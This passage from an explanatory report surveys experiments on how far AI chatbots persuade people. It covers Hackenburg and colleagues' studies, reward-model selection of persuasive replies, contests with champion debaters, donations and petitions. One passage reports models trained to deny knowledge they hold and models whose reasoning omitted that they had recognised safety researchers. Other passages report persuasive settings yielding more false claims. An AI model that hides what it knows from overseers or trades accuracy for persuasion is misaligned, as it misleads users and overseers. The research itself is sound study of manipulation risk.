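where *w*ₖ is the group's weights and *b*ₖ is a constant. The probe picks the group with the highest score. In a toy model with just two activations, *h* = (2, −1), and both constants at zero, weights of (1, 0) for "teenager" and (−1, 1) for "pensioner" give scores of 2 and −3, so the probe picks "teenager".

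*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* applied this to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and found that probes could separate four age groups. When a user of a different age took over mid-conversation, the estimate changed within one or two turns, or immediately if the new user announced the change. The model was poor at acknowledging this information or acting on it.

Separating the groups is weak evidence unless the probe also works on new conversations. Each layer of this model represents a piece of text with 3,072 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can usually separate two groups totalling up to 3,073 examples, even if the labels are random. Success on new conversations shows that the activations contain information about age, but the text itself also contains that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can push the activations towards another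 age group and see whether the replies change.

Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* trained models to know a fact, such as the user's gender, and to act on it while denying that they knew it. It then tried to recover the fact by prompting the models and examining their activations. Models can also leave out relevant information without being trained to hide it. *User awareness in frontier models* found that recognising certain people, especially AI safety researchers, changed models' predictions of their own behaviour. The models rarely mentioned this in their reasoning, so an operator who reads only the reasoning could easily miss it.

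### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that answers as a particular person would, usually built from an interview with that person or their past survey answers. The laptop store can't run an experiment that needs thousands of customers on a single shopper, but it could try a thousand messages on her twin overnight and send her the one that did best.

Researchers can score a twin by asking it and the person the same questions and counting how often their answers match. This score needs to be compared with how consistently the person answers and with how well a guess based on demographics does. In an invented example, suppose the twin matches 60% of the shopper's answers. If she repeats only 80% of her own answers two weeks later, the twin reaches 60 ÷ 80 = 75% of her own accuracy. If the most common answer among women of her age matches 55% of her answers, the interview has added only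 5 of a possible 25 percentage points.

A twin can also score well without telling people apart. If 90% of customers dislike pushy salespeople, a twin that always predicts dislike will score well on that question but be wrong about the other 10%, the customers the store would want to treat differently.

Simulated people can also be tested for consistency. *PICon* (2026) questions them over many turns to find where they contradict themselves, and it also recruited 63 human participants. Contradictions, such as two different birthplaces, show that a twin is faulty, but a twin that never contradicts itself may still not match the person it is meant to simulate.

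A person's own approval may not show that a model has described them accurately either. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) built agents from interviews and let participants edit the descriptions of themselves. It warns that taking part may lead people to trust the agents too much, and its consent form states that AI systems can misrepresent or stereotype people.

Errors in a twin matter more when an institution uses it to choose among many messages. The message that scores best out of a thousand is likely to have a score that is too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's worth. The store would have to try the winning message on real customers to find out how well it works.

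### Predicting a choice and changing it

Someone could predict perfectly what a person will do and still not know how to change it. In an invented example, a store knows exactly how likely each of three customers is to buy an extended warranty, with and without a sales message.

| | Chance of buying without the message | Chance of buying with it | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
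| Customer B | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Customer C | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

A system that predicts purchases would rank A first, although the message has no effect on her. It would rank C above B, although the message makes C less likely to buy. The store needs to know the message's effect on each customer, shown in the last column, but it can never observe this directly because each customer either gets the message or doesn't. It has to estimate the effect with a randomised experiment and then assume that each person resembles the group.

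Tests of what a model can infer about a person do not measure whether that knowledge makes its messages more persuasive, which requires experiments on people. An agent that finds someone's home address, for example, has learned nothing obvious about what would change her mind on tariffs. Gausen similarly argues that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies but cannot show their effect, which depends on the listener, the setting and the length of the conversation.

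An institution can sometimes use what it knows about a person without persuading anyone. It could coerce the person by threatening to reveal the affair in the dossier. Even without a threat, people who know that a government can cheaply compile such a file on them may keep their opinions to themselves.

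## Experiments on how far one conversation moves opinion

Experiments that compare chatbots as persuaders need thousands of participants, because one chatbot often beats another by only a point or two. The most detailed are in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In each conversation, a British adult discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals.

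One of the issues was whether the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, answered two similar questions and explained their views in writing. Each then chatted with a randomly chosen model, whose system prompt told it to persuade them to take one side without revealing that goal. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, they answered the same three questions. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or office work.

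On average, a persuasive conversation left people 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 15.2 points. The researchers contacted some participants again a month after the participants had talked to GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Reading a single written argument produced roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them about 3 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved them 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but that experiment was smaller and could easily have missed a gap of 3 points.

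### Bigger models and newer versions

Models trained with more computing power do better at most things, so they might also persuade better. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The results roughly fit a straight line:

effect in points = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(training compute)

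Ten times the compute adds about 1.6 points, and a hundred times adds about 3.2. The gain from ten times the compute was slightly larger, at 1.83 points, for a set of open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. It was only 0.32 points for models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, and the true gain for those models could well be zero.

OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025, and the researchers assume that both used about the same compute. The older version moved people 8.6 points and the newer one 11.8. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which were probably much larger. When the researchers pooled all the conditions that tested both versions, the gap was 3.5 points, more than the trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

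Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. An operator that rents a model could therefore get a noticeably more persuasive one through a routine update, without anyone having intended it.

### How a reward model picks the reply

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, using about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

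A reward model worked better. This is a second model that reads a conversation, looks at a possible next reply, and predicts how persuasive it will be. The researchers built and used theirs as follows:

1. They took 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on.
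3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the final persuasive effect from each partial conversation. It also had to predict the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which discouraged it from memorising quirks of the data.
4. In a new conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies to each message (20 in the last experiment), and the reward model scored them all.
5. The person saw only the reply with the highest score. When she answered, the process started again.

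Suppose the participant discussing net zero writes that her gas bill has already doubled. One of the chatbot's candidate replies compares the price of wind power with that of gas, another cites a forecast of future bills, and a third describes a subsidy for insulation. If the reward model predicts final opinion shifts of 6, 9 and 4 points respectively, she sees only the reply citing the forecast. This method selects among the chatbot's replies without changing its weights.

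The reward model does not have to be very accurate for this to work. If the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve, the average gain per reply is

gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

where *r* is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, and *m* depends on the number of candidates. It is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. With an invented spread of 1 point and a weak correlation of 0.2, each reply gains about a third of a point. Over seven replies that comes to 2.3 points, if the gains simply add up. Writing 20 candidates instead of 12 increases the gain by only 15%, whereas doubling the variety of the candidates doubles it.

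In the experiment, the reward model added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open Llama models from Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. The reward model added only 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models, which started at 9.8. The researchers suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The formula would predict a smaller gain in that case.

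They conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive chatbot this way. The small Llama can run on a laptop, but the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's paid service. Someone copying the method would also need thousands of conversations with known outcomes. A company with a popular assistant could collect these more easily than a small political group, especially if the outcome is a purchase. The method might also work better if the reward model had more varied replies to choose from, such as one using statistics and another telling a personal story. In this experiment, every candidate reply followed the same instructions.

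### Facts, true and false

Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The plain prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to show that many people agreed, to appeal to the user's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The most successful, the information prompt, told it to present facts and evidence, especially ones the user probably didn't know. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain prompt. They may still work for a human canvasser, since people may care less about being listened to by software.

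The number of checkable claims the AI made seems to explain a good part of the difference. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that came from the researchers' choices of model, training and prompt.

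The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, but they did not directly assign the number of claims. The information prompt also told models to sound authoritative, anticipate misconceptions and use analogies, any of which could have made them more persuasive. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts to compare, the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

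The researchers also checked whether the claims were true. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims, and a version of it with web search rated each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

More persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. Under the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in a later one. GPT-4.5 scored at least 12 points higher in the later experiment whichever prompt it had, so the exact percentages look unreliable, but the drop appeared both times. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one, and the reward model lowered the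 Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

The researchers estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of AI model, training and prompt. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then looked at how far the participants' opinions had actually moved.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
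| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and seven in a highly persuasive one.

Across all the conditions, false claims added no persuasive power once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would be more persuasive than the truth, it made slightly more false claims than under the ordinary information prompt and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not "more compelling than truth". According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively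 sway voters*, Rand guesses that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

If that is right, an operator could cut some false claims without losing much persuasion. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama models' accuracy by about 5 points and left their persuasiveness nearly unchanged. But an operator that measures only persuasion has no reason to look for ways to do this, and its models would probably come to make more claims and more errors without the operator intending to deceive anyone.

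### Presidential candidates

People may have weaker opinions about most of those 707 issues than about who should run their country. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates in three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale in the months before the 2024 election. Each then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, focusing either on policy or on the candidate's personal qualities.

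In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as Waldron reports, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote that day, and those answers shifted by about 2 percentage points. After 41 days, about 34% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which would be about one point on the scale.

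The same method worked much better elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles asked about their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In a related experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, the effects were roughly 10 to 23 points depending on the group. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. This fits the British results, where the most successful prompt told models to look for facts people didn't know. Differences in polarisation or voting systems could also have contributed, and three elections are too few to separate these explanations.

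In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. These chatbots mostly told stories instead, and they were much less persuasive. This is better evidence that facts matter than a correlation between persuasiveness and the number of claims. But one of *Nature*'s referees objected to the prompt as "extremely lobotomizing", because it also forbade critical thinking and any reason-based persuasion. The instructions might have made the chatbots less persuasive by making them worse at conversation in general. In Poland, a prompt that asked the chatbot to persuade without saying how did about as well as the researchers' detailed instructions, though the estimate was imprecise.

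The chatbots had their largest effects on people who supported the other candidate. This doesn't fit well with some psychologists' view that people dismiss facts that count against their own side. Part of the pattern arises because supporters had less room to move, since someone who already rates a candidate 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. But if people had simply rejected unwelcome facts, the opposition voters should have barely moved.

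In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. The inaccuracy didn't seem to help them persuade people. The chatbot for Trump was less accurate than the one for Harris but no more persuasive.

Waldron describes the largest US effect as about four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but Lin and colleagues told the referees that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US race. The comparison is rough because the advertising experiments involved different people in different years.

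### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a chatbot and an advertisement in the same experiment. In two experiments in August and November 2025, they tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

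Watching a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, and talking to a chatbot raised it by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of people who support the policy at all, so they aren't comparable with the British figures on a 100-point scale. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the advertisement had an effect of 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots 13.6.

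The tuition result is good evidence that these chatbots are more persuasive than this kind of advertisement, at least immediately afterwards. The earlier study, which used the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But a chatbot conversation takes much more of a person's time than a short video. In the typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. Some of the chatbot's advantage may come from this longer exposure, and a campaign can show someone a video without getting them to type anything.

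In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 percentage points across both prompts, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Claude had also come first and Grok last overall in the first experiment. Each model received either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that had worked best in Britain, which complicates the ranking.

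| Effect in percentage points | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in the experiment with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The standard errors run from about 2 to 5 points, so small gaps in the table mean little, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment. Comparisons of models' persuasiveness are therefore of limited use unless they specify how the operator instructed each model.

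Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people's opinions moved, which casts some doubt on the idea that more facts mean more persuasion. Urging people to take some action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, and rebutting them had the strongest negative one. These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced, and it has more to rebut when someone is resisting.

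Perhaps both sets of results are right for the models they tested. Telling a model to give more facts could help if it gives few by default, but might make its replies read like lectures if it already gives plenty. Neither study tests this directly. An operator could settle the question for its own users with an A/B test.

The models' effects were larger when they argued for a policy than when they argued against it (26.2 and 11.8 percentage points for Claude). The researchers had each chatbot argue against whatever the participant already believed, so different people heard each side, and those who opposed the policies may just have been easier to move. Democrats tend to favour both policies, but the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI persuades people more easily towards the left.

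The companies' safeguards rarely stopped the models from trying to persuade people. In the first experiment, no model refused. In the second, Claude once declined to take a side and discussed both instead.

### AI and human persuaders on average

Studies that compare AI with human persuaders give less dramatic results when combined. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. AI influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as a newscast, but not in two-way communication, such as a live chat.

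A smaller meta-analysis from 2025 pooled seven studies and also found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. The studies used different models and formats, and their results differed. Such an average is a poor guide to the best system available today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model writing single messages does 4 points worse than a human and a newer one holding conversations does 4 points better. The average difference is zero, which describes neither model. The British experiments found differences of several points between models and between formats, so averages over older systems probably understate what current ones can do. These averages also depend on which humans the AI was compared with, since an ordinary volunteer is much easier to beat than a professional.

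People's response to an argument may also depend on who they think is making it. Tomaino and colleagues found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Arguing back, even silently, is one of the main ways people resist persuasion, so a chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI might meet less resistance than a human canvasser making the same points. Disclosure would then protect people less than it appears to. But this effect probably isn't the main reason chatbots persuade. Waldron describes an experiment by Rand, Gordon Pennycook and others in which a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

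### Whether participants meant it

Participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who spends nine minutes with a chatbot that argues for net zero, and then answers the same questions again, can easily guess what the study is about, and she loses nothing by moving the slider a few points.

The control group only partly addresses this objection. Its members also rated the policy twice, and most of them talked to a chatbot, so the effect can't come from repeated questions or from enjoying the chat. But nobody in the control group heard an argument for either side, so they had no position to go along with out of politeness.

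The follow-ups are more convincing because a person who moved the slider to be polite would have to remember a month later which way she had moved it and still care. Some people might do so to appear consistent, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the 36% to 42% of the effect that remained. Forgetting presumably explains some of the effect that disappeared, and politeness could explain some too.

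Politeness is an even weaker explanation for the differences between conditions. Participants didn't know whether they had the August or the March version of GPT-4o, and had no obvious reason to be more polite to the March one. If everyone adds 3 points out of politeness, those points cancel when researchers compare two chatbots. Politeness would also have to be much stronger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. A more convincing chatbot might make people feel more pressure to agree, so comparing chatbots may not fully remove the effect. Still, findings about which model or prompt persuades more deserve more trust than estimates of how many points opinion moved.

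None of these experiments measured how people voted. Lin and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study before election day to avoid affecting real votes. That was the right decision, but it means the only evidence is people's own reports of how they would vote.

### Who would have the conversation

The researchers paid people to take part, so these experiments measure the effect of a conversation but not whether people would otherwise have one. British participants could have left after two turns with their basic payment and stayed for seven on average, so they can't have found it too tedious. But they had already agreed to take a survey and were sitting in front of it. Hackenburg and colleagues think the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

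People who would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot could also differ from those in the experiments. Lin and colleagues found larger effects on participants who trusted AI and smaller ones on those more involved in politics. People involved in politics are probably also the most likely to seek out such a chatbot.

Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. People using a campaign chatbot that is honestly labelled would know this too. But people who open an assistant to plan dinner don't expect it to argue for a tax policy, so the effect of a nine-minute argument that participants agreed to have is a poor guide to the effect a passing remark could have.

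## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

Until recently, experienced debaters could match a language model. *This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, against 20 of them in 100 debates. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 contestants. A debater can impress raters without changing anyone's mind, but newer models have since beaten skilled people at changing minds too.

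*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), since revised and retitled, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then matched each participant live with an AI model or a human persuader, without saying which, for a text conversation of two to ten turns. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier British experiments.

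### The human persuaders

The researchers recruited 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel as a baseline. They also held a four-round tournament over three weeks among 1,154 panel members to find people who might beat the AI, and invited roughly the top tenth to face it.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, and the researchers paid each of them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each skilled group could win £1,000.

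| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Champion debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary volunteers, a smaller gap than AI's lead over the debaters. The canvassers were no more persuasive than the tournament winners, despite their experience.

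The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because an average could hide a few exceptional individuals. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. Estimates from a small number of conversations are noisy, so the method pulls each person's result towards their group's average, which could also hide someone unusually persuasive. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

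AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out more opposed to the proposal.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also choose any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there.

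After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with the AI conversations in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table above pools the AI results from three experiments.)

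Slowing the AI worked much better. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers delayed the AI's replies by an average of 92 seconds and told it to write shorter messages. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

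*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the AI's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. If the debaters' average is 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 halfway through, the next target is (54 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 48 words.

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
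| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When the AI was slowed to human typing speed, the difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters were among the best in the world and had received eight hours of coaching. The slowed AI's effect was still about 5 points larger than that of ordinary volunteers in the first experiment. An institution that had to slow its chatbot to this speed could therefore still be about as persuasive as champion debaters, in an almost unlimited number of conversations.

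### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Earlier experiments had suggested that chatbots persuade by making many checkable claims, and the slowed AI tests this better than most. The restrictions cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

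In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, which is some evidence against the explanation that the contest simply suited a machine that recites facts.

Still, the restrictions made the AI's messages shorter and slower as well as less dense, and someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. The slowed AI also seemed more human to participants. If Tomaino and colleagues are right that people argue back less against an AI, participants may have resisted the slowed AI more for that reason alone. To separate these explanations, researchers could deliver long messages slowly, or short ones immediately.

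The debaters' own figures also don't fully fit the explanation. Their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, yet they were then as persuasive as an AI making about 12. A debater's claim was apparently more persuasive on average than an AI's, perhaps because debaters choose their points more carefully. So the number of claims probably explains much of AI's advantage, but other things must also make a conversation persuasive.

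It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or a longer list might be more likely to include a claim that matters to the person being persuaded. If the last explanation is right, an institution that already knew which argument that person cared about could leave out most of the others.

Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. How much false information people hear therefore depends mostly on which model an operator chooses and how the operator instructs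 it, since listeners are unlikely to complain.

### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this charity to suit the human persuaders, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

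Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the two groups, about 15 pence, was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts.

Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The canvassers' record supports this, since AppcoUK had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Persuading someone to give £36 of their own money is probably a different skill from persuading them to give up more of a £1 windfall. Still, the result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers.

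### Signing petitions

A larger study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. The AI tried to get each person to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or to oppose facial recognition. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

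The AI's conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic such as recycling. Citing a review by AISI, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that the share of people signing rose from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second experiment.

Some participants may have signed because they felt awkward refusing. This would distort a survey of opinions, but a signature counts whatever the reason for it, and human canvassers presumably get many signatures the same way.

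The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effects on opinions and signatures had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies' effects on signatures also varied too little, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, for a correlation to show up easily.

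The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. Having them plan when and how they would act (21.2 percentage points) or leading them through a series of gradually firmer commitments (20.6) worked better. A prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies worked best.

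The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. For example, someone who already thought that trees deserve protection, but had never acted on it, might sign after ten minutes with a chatbot without changing her opinion.

If this holds for other actions, ranking models or prompts by how far they move opinion could mislead a company that cares about purchases or a party that cares about turnout. This also makes it harder to explain the donation result by the number of claims. Perhaps facts about what an action will achieve work differently from facts about the issue. Donors' own accounts don't settle the question, because they rated the AI above the canvassers on every persuasive technique they were asked about, including ones it had no instructions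 to use. They may have rated it highly on everything because they felt convinced.

### Five to ten months later

In a September 2026 follow-up to the expert contests, 2,782 participants rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Effect on opinion | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

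The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), while the human persuaders' remaining effect was not. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after one month in their earlier experiments with GPT-4o.

The researchers gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. They detected no effect at that point of either the AI or the canvassers on how much people gave.

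How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A party that talks to voters well before an election needs the effect to last until they vote, and these figures suggest that very little of it would. A charity or a shop needs only one decision, which it can ask for at the end of the conversation. The petition organisers also collected email addresses, so they could ask again. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

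### The limits of a typed conversation with a stranger

The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when it was limited to human speed, so anything in the experiments that slowed the humans down matters a good deal. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs would be faster.

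Speech would change the contest more. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster, but a chatbot that speaks can't go much faster than its listener can follow. A spoken debate would therefore be closer to the condition in which AI and humans tied, even apart from anything people gain from a voice or a face.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. None of these experiments compared AI with someone the participant already trusted, such as a doctor or an old friend, who might be much more persuasive than a champion debater.

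Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional, well below what these experiments suggest. The estimate is lower partly because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, including building relationships and influencing whole populations, and partly because AI's visible effects in the world seem small. Linch also thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, since ethical rules limit how researchers can use them.

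Every persuader in the experiments, human or AI, had a paid audience, and this was their greatest advantage. Participants earned about £12 an hour, and half of the policy conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbot texted voters and got a reply from 1.7% of them. If the experimental effects carried over to such a campaign, AI would be about 55% more persuasive per conversation than champion debaters. A campaign using debaters could gain as much by raising its response rate from 1.7% to 2.6%.

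## Experiments on tailoring the message to the individual

The AI models that beat champion debaters followed the same instructions whoever they were talking to. An institution that knows something about each person could instead tailor its arguments to them, a practice political campaigns call microtargeting. Experiments that compare tailored with untailored messages have mostly found little or no gain from tailoring, but the persuaders in these experiments knew far less about people than a large platform does.

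### Demographic facts

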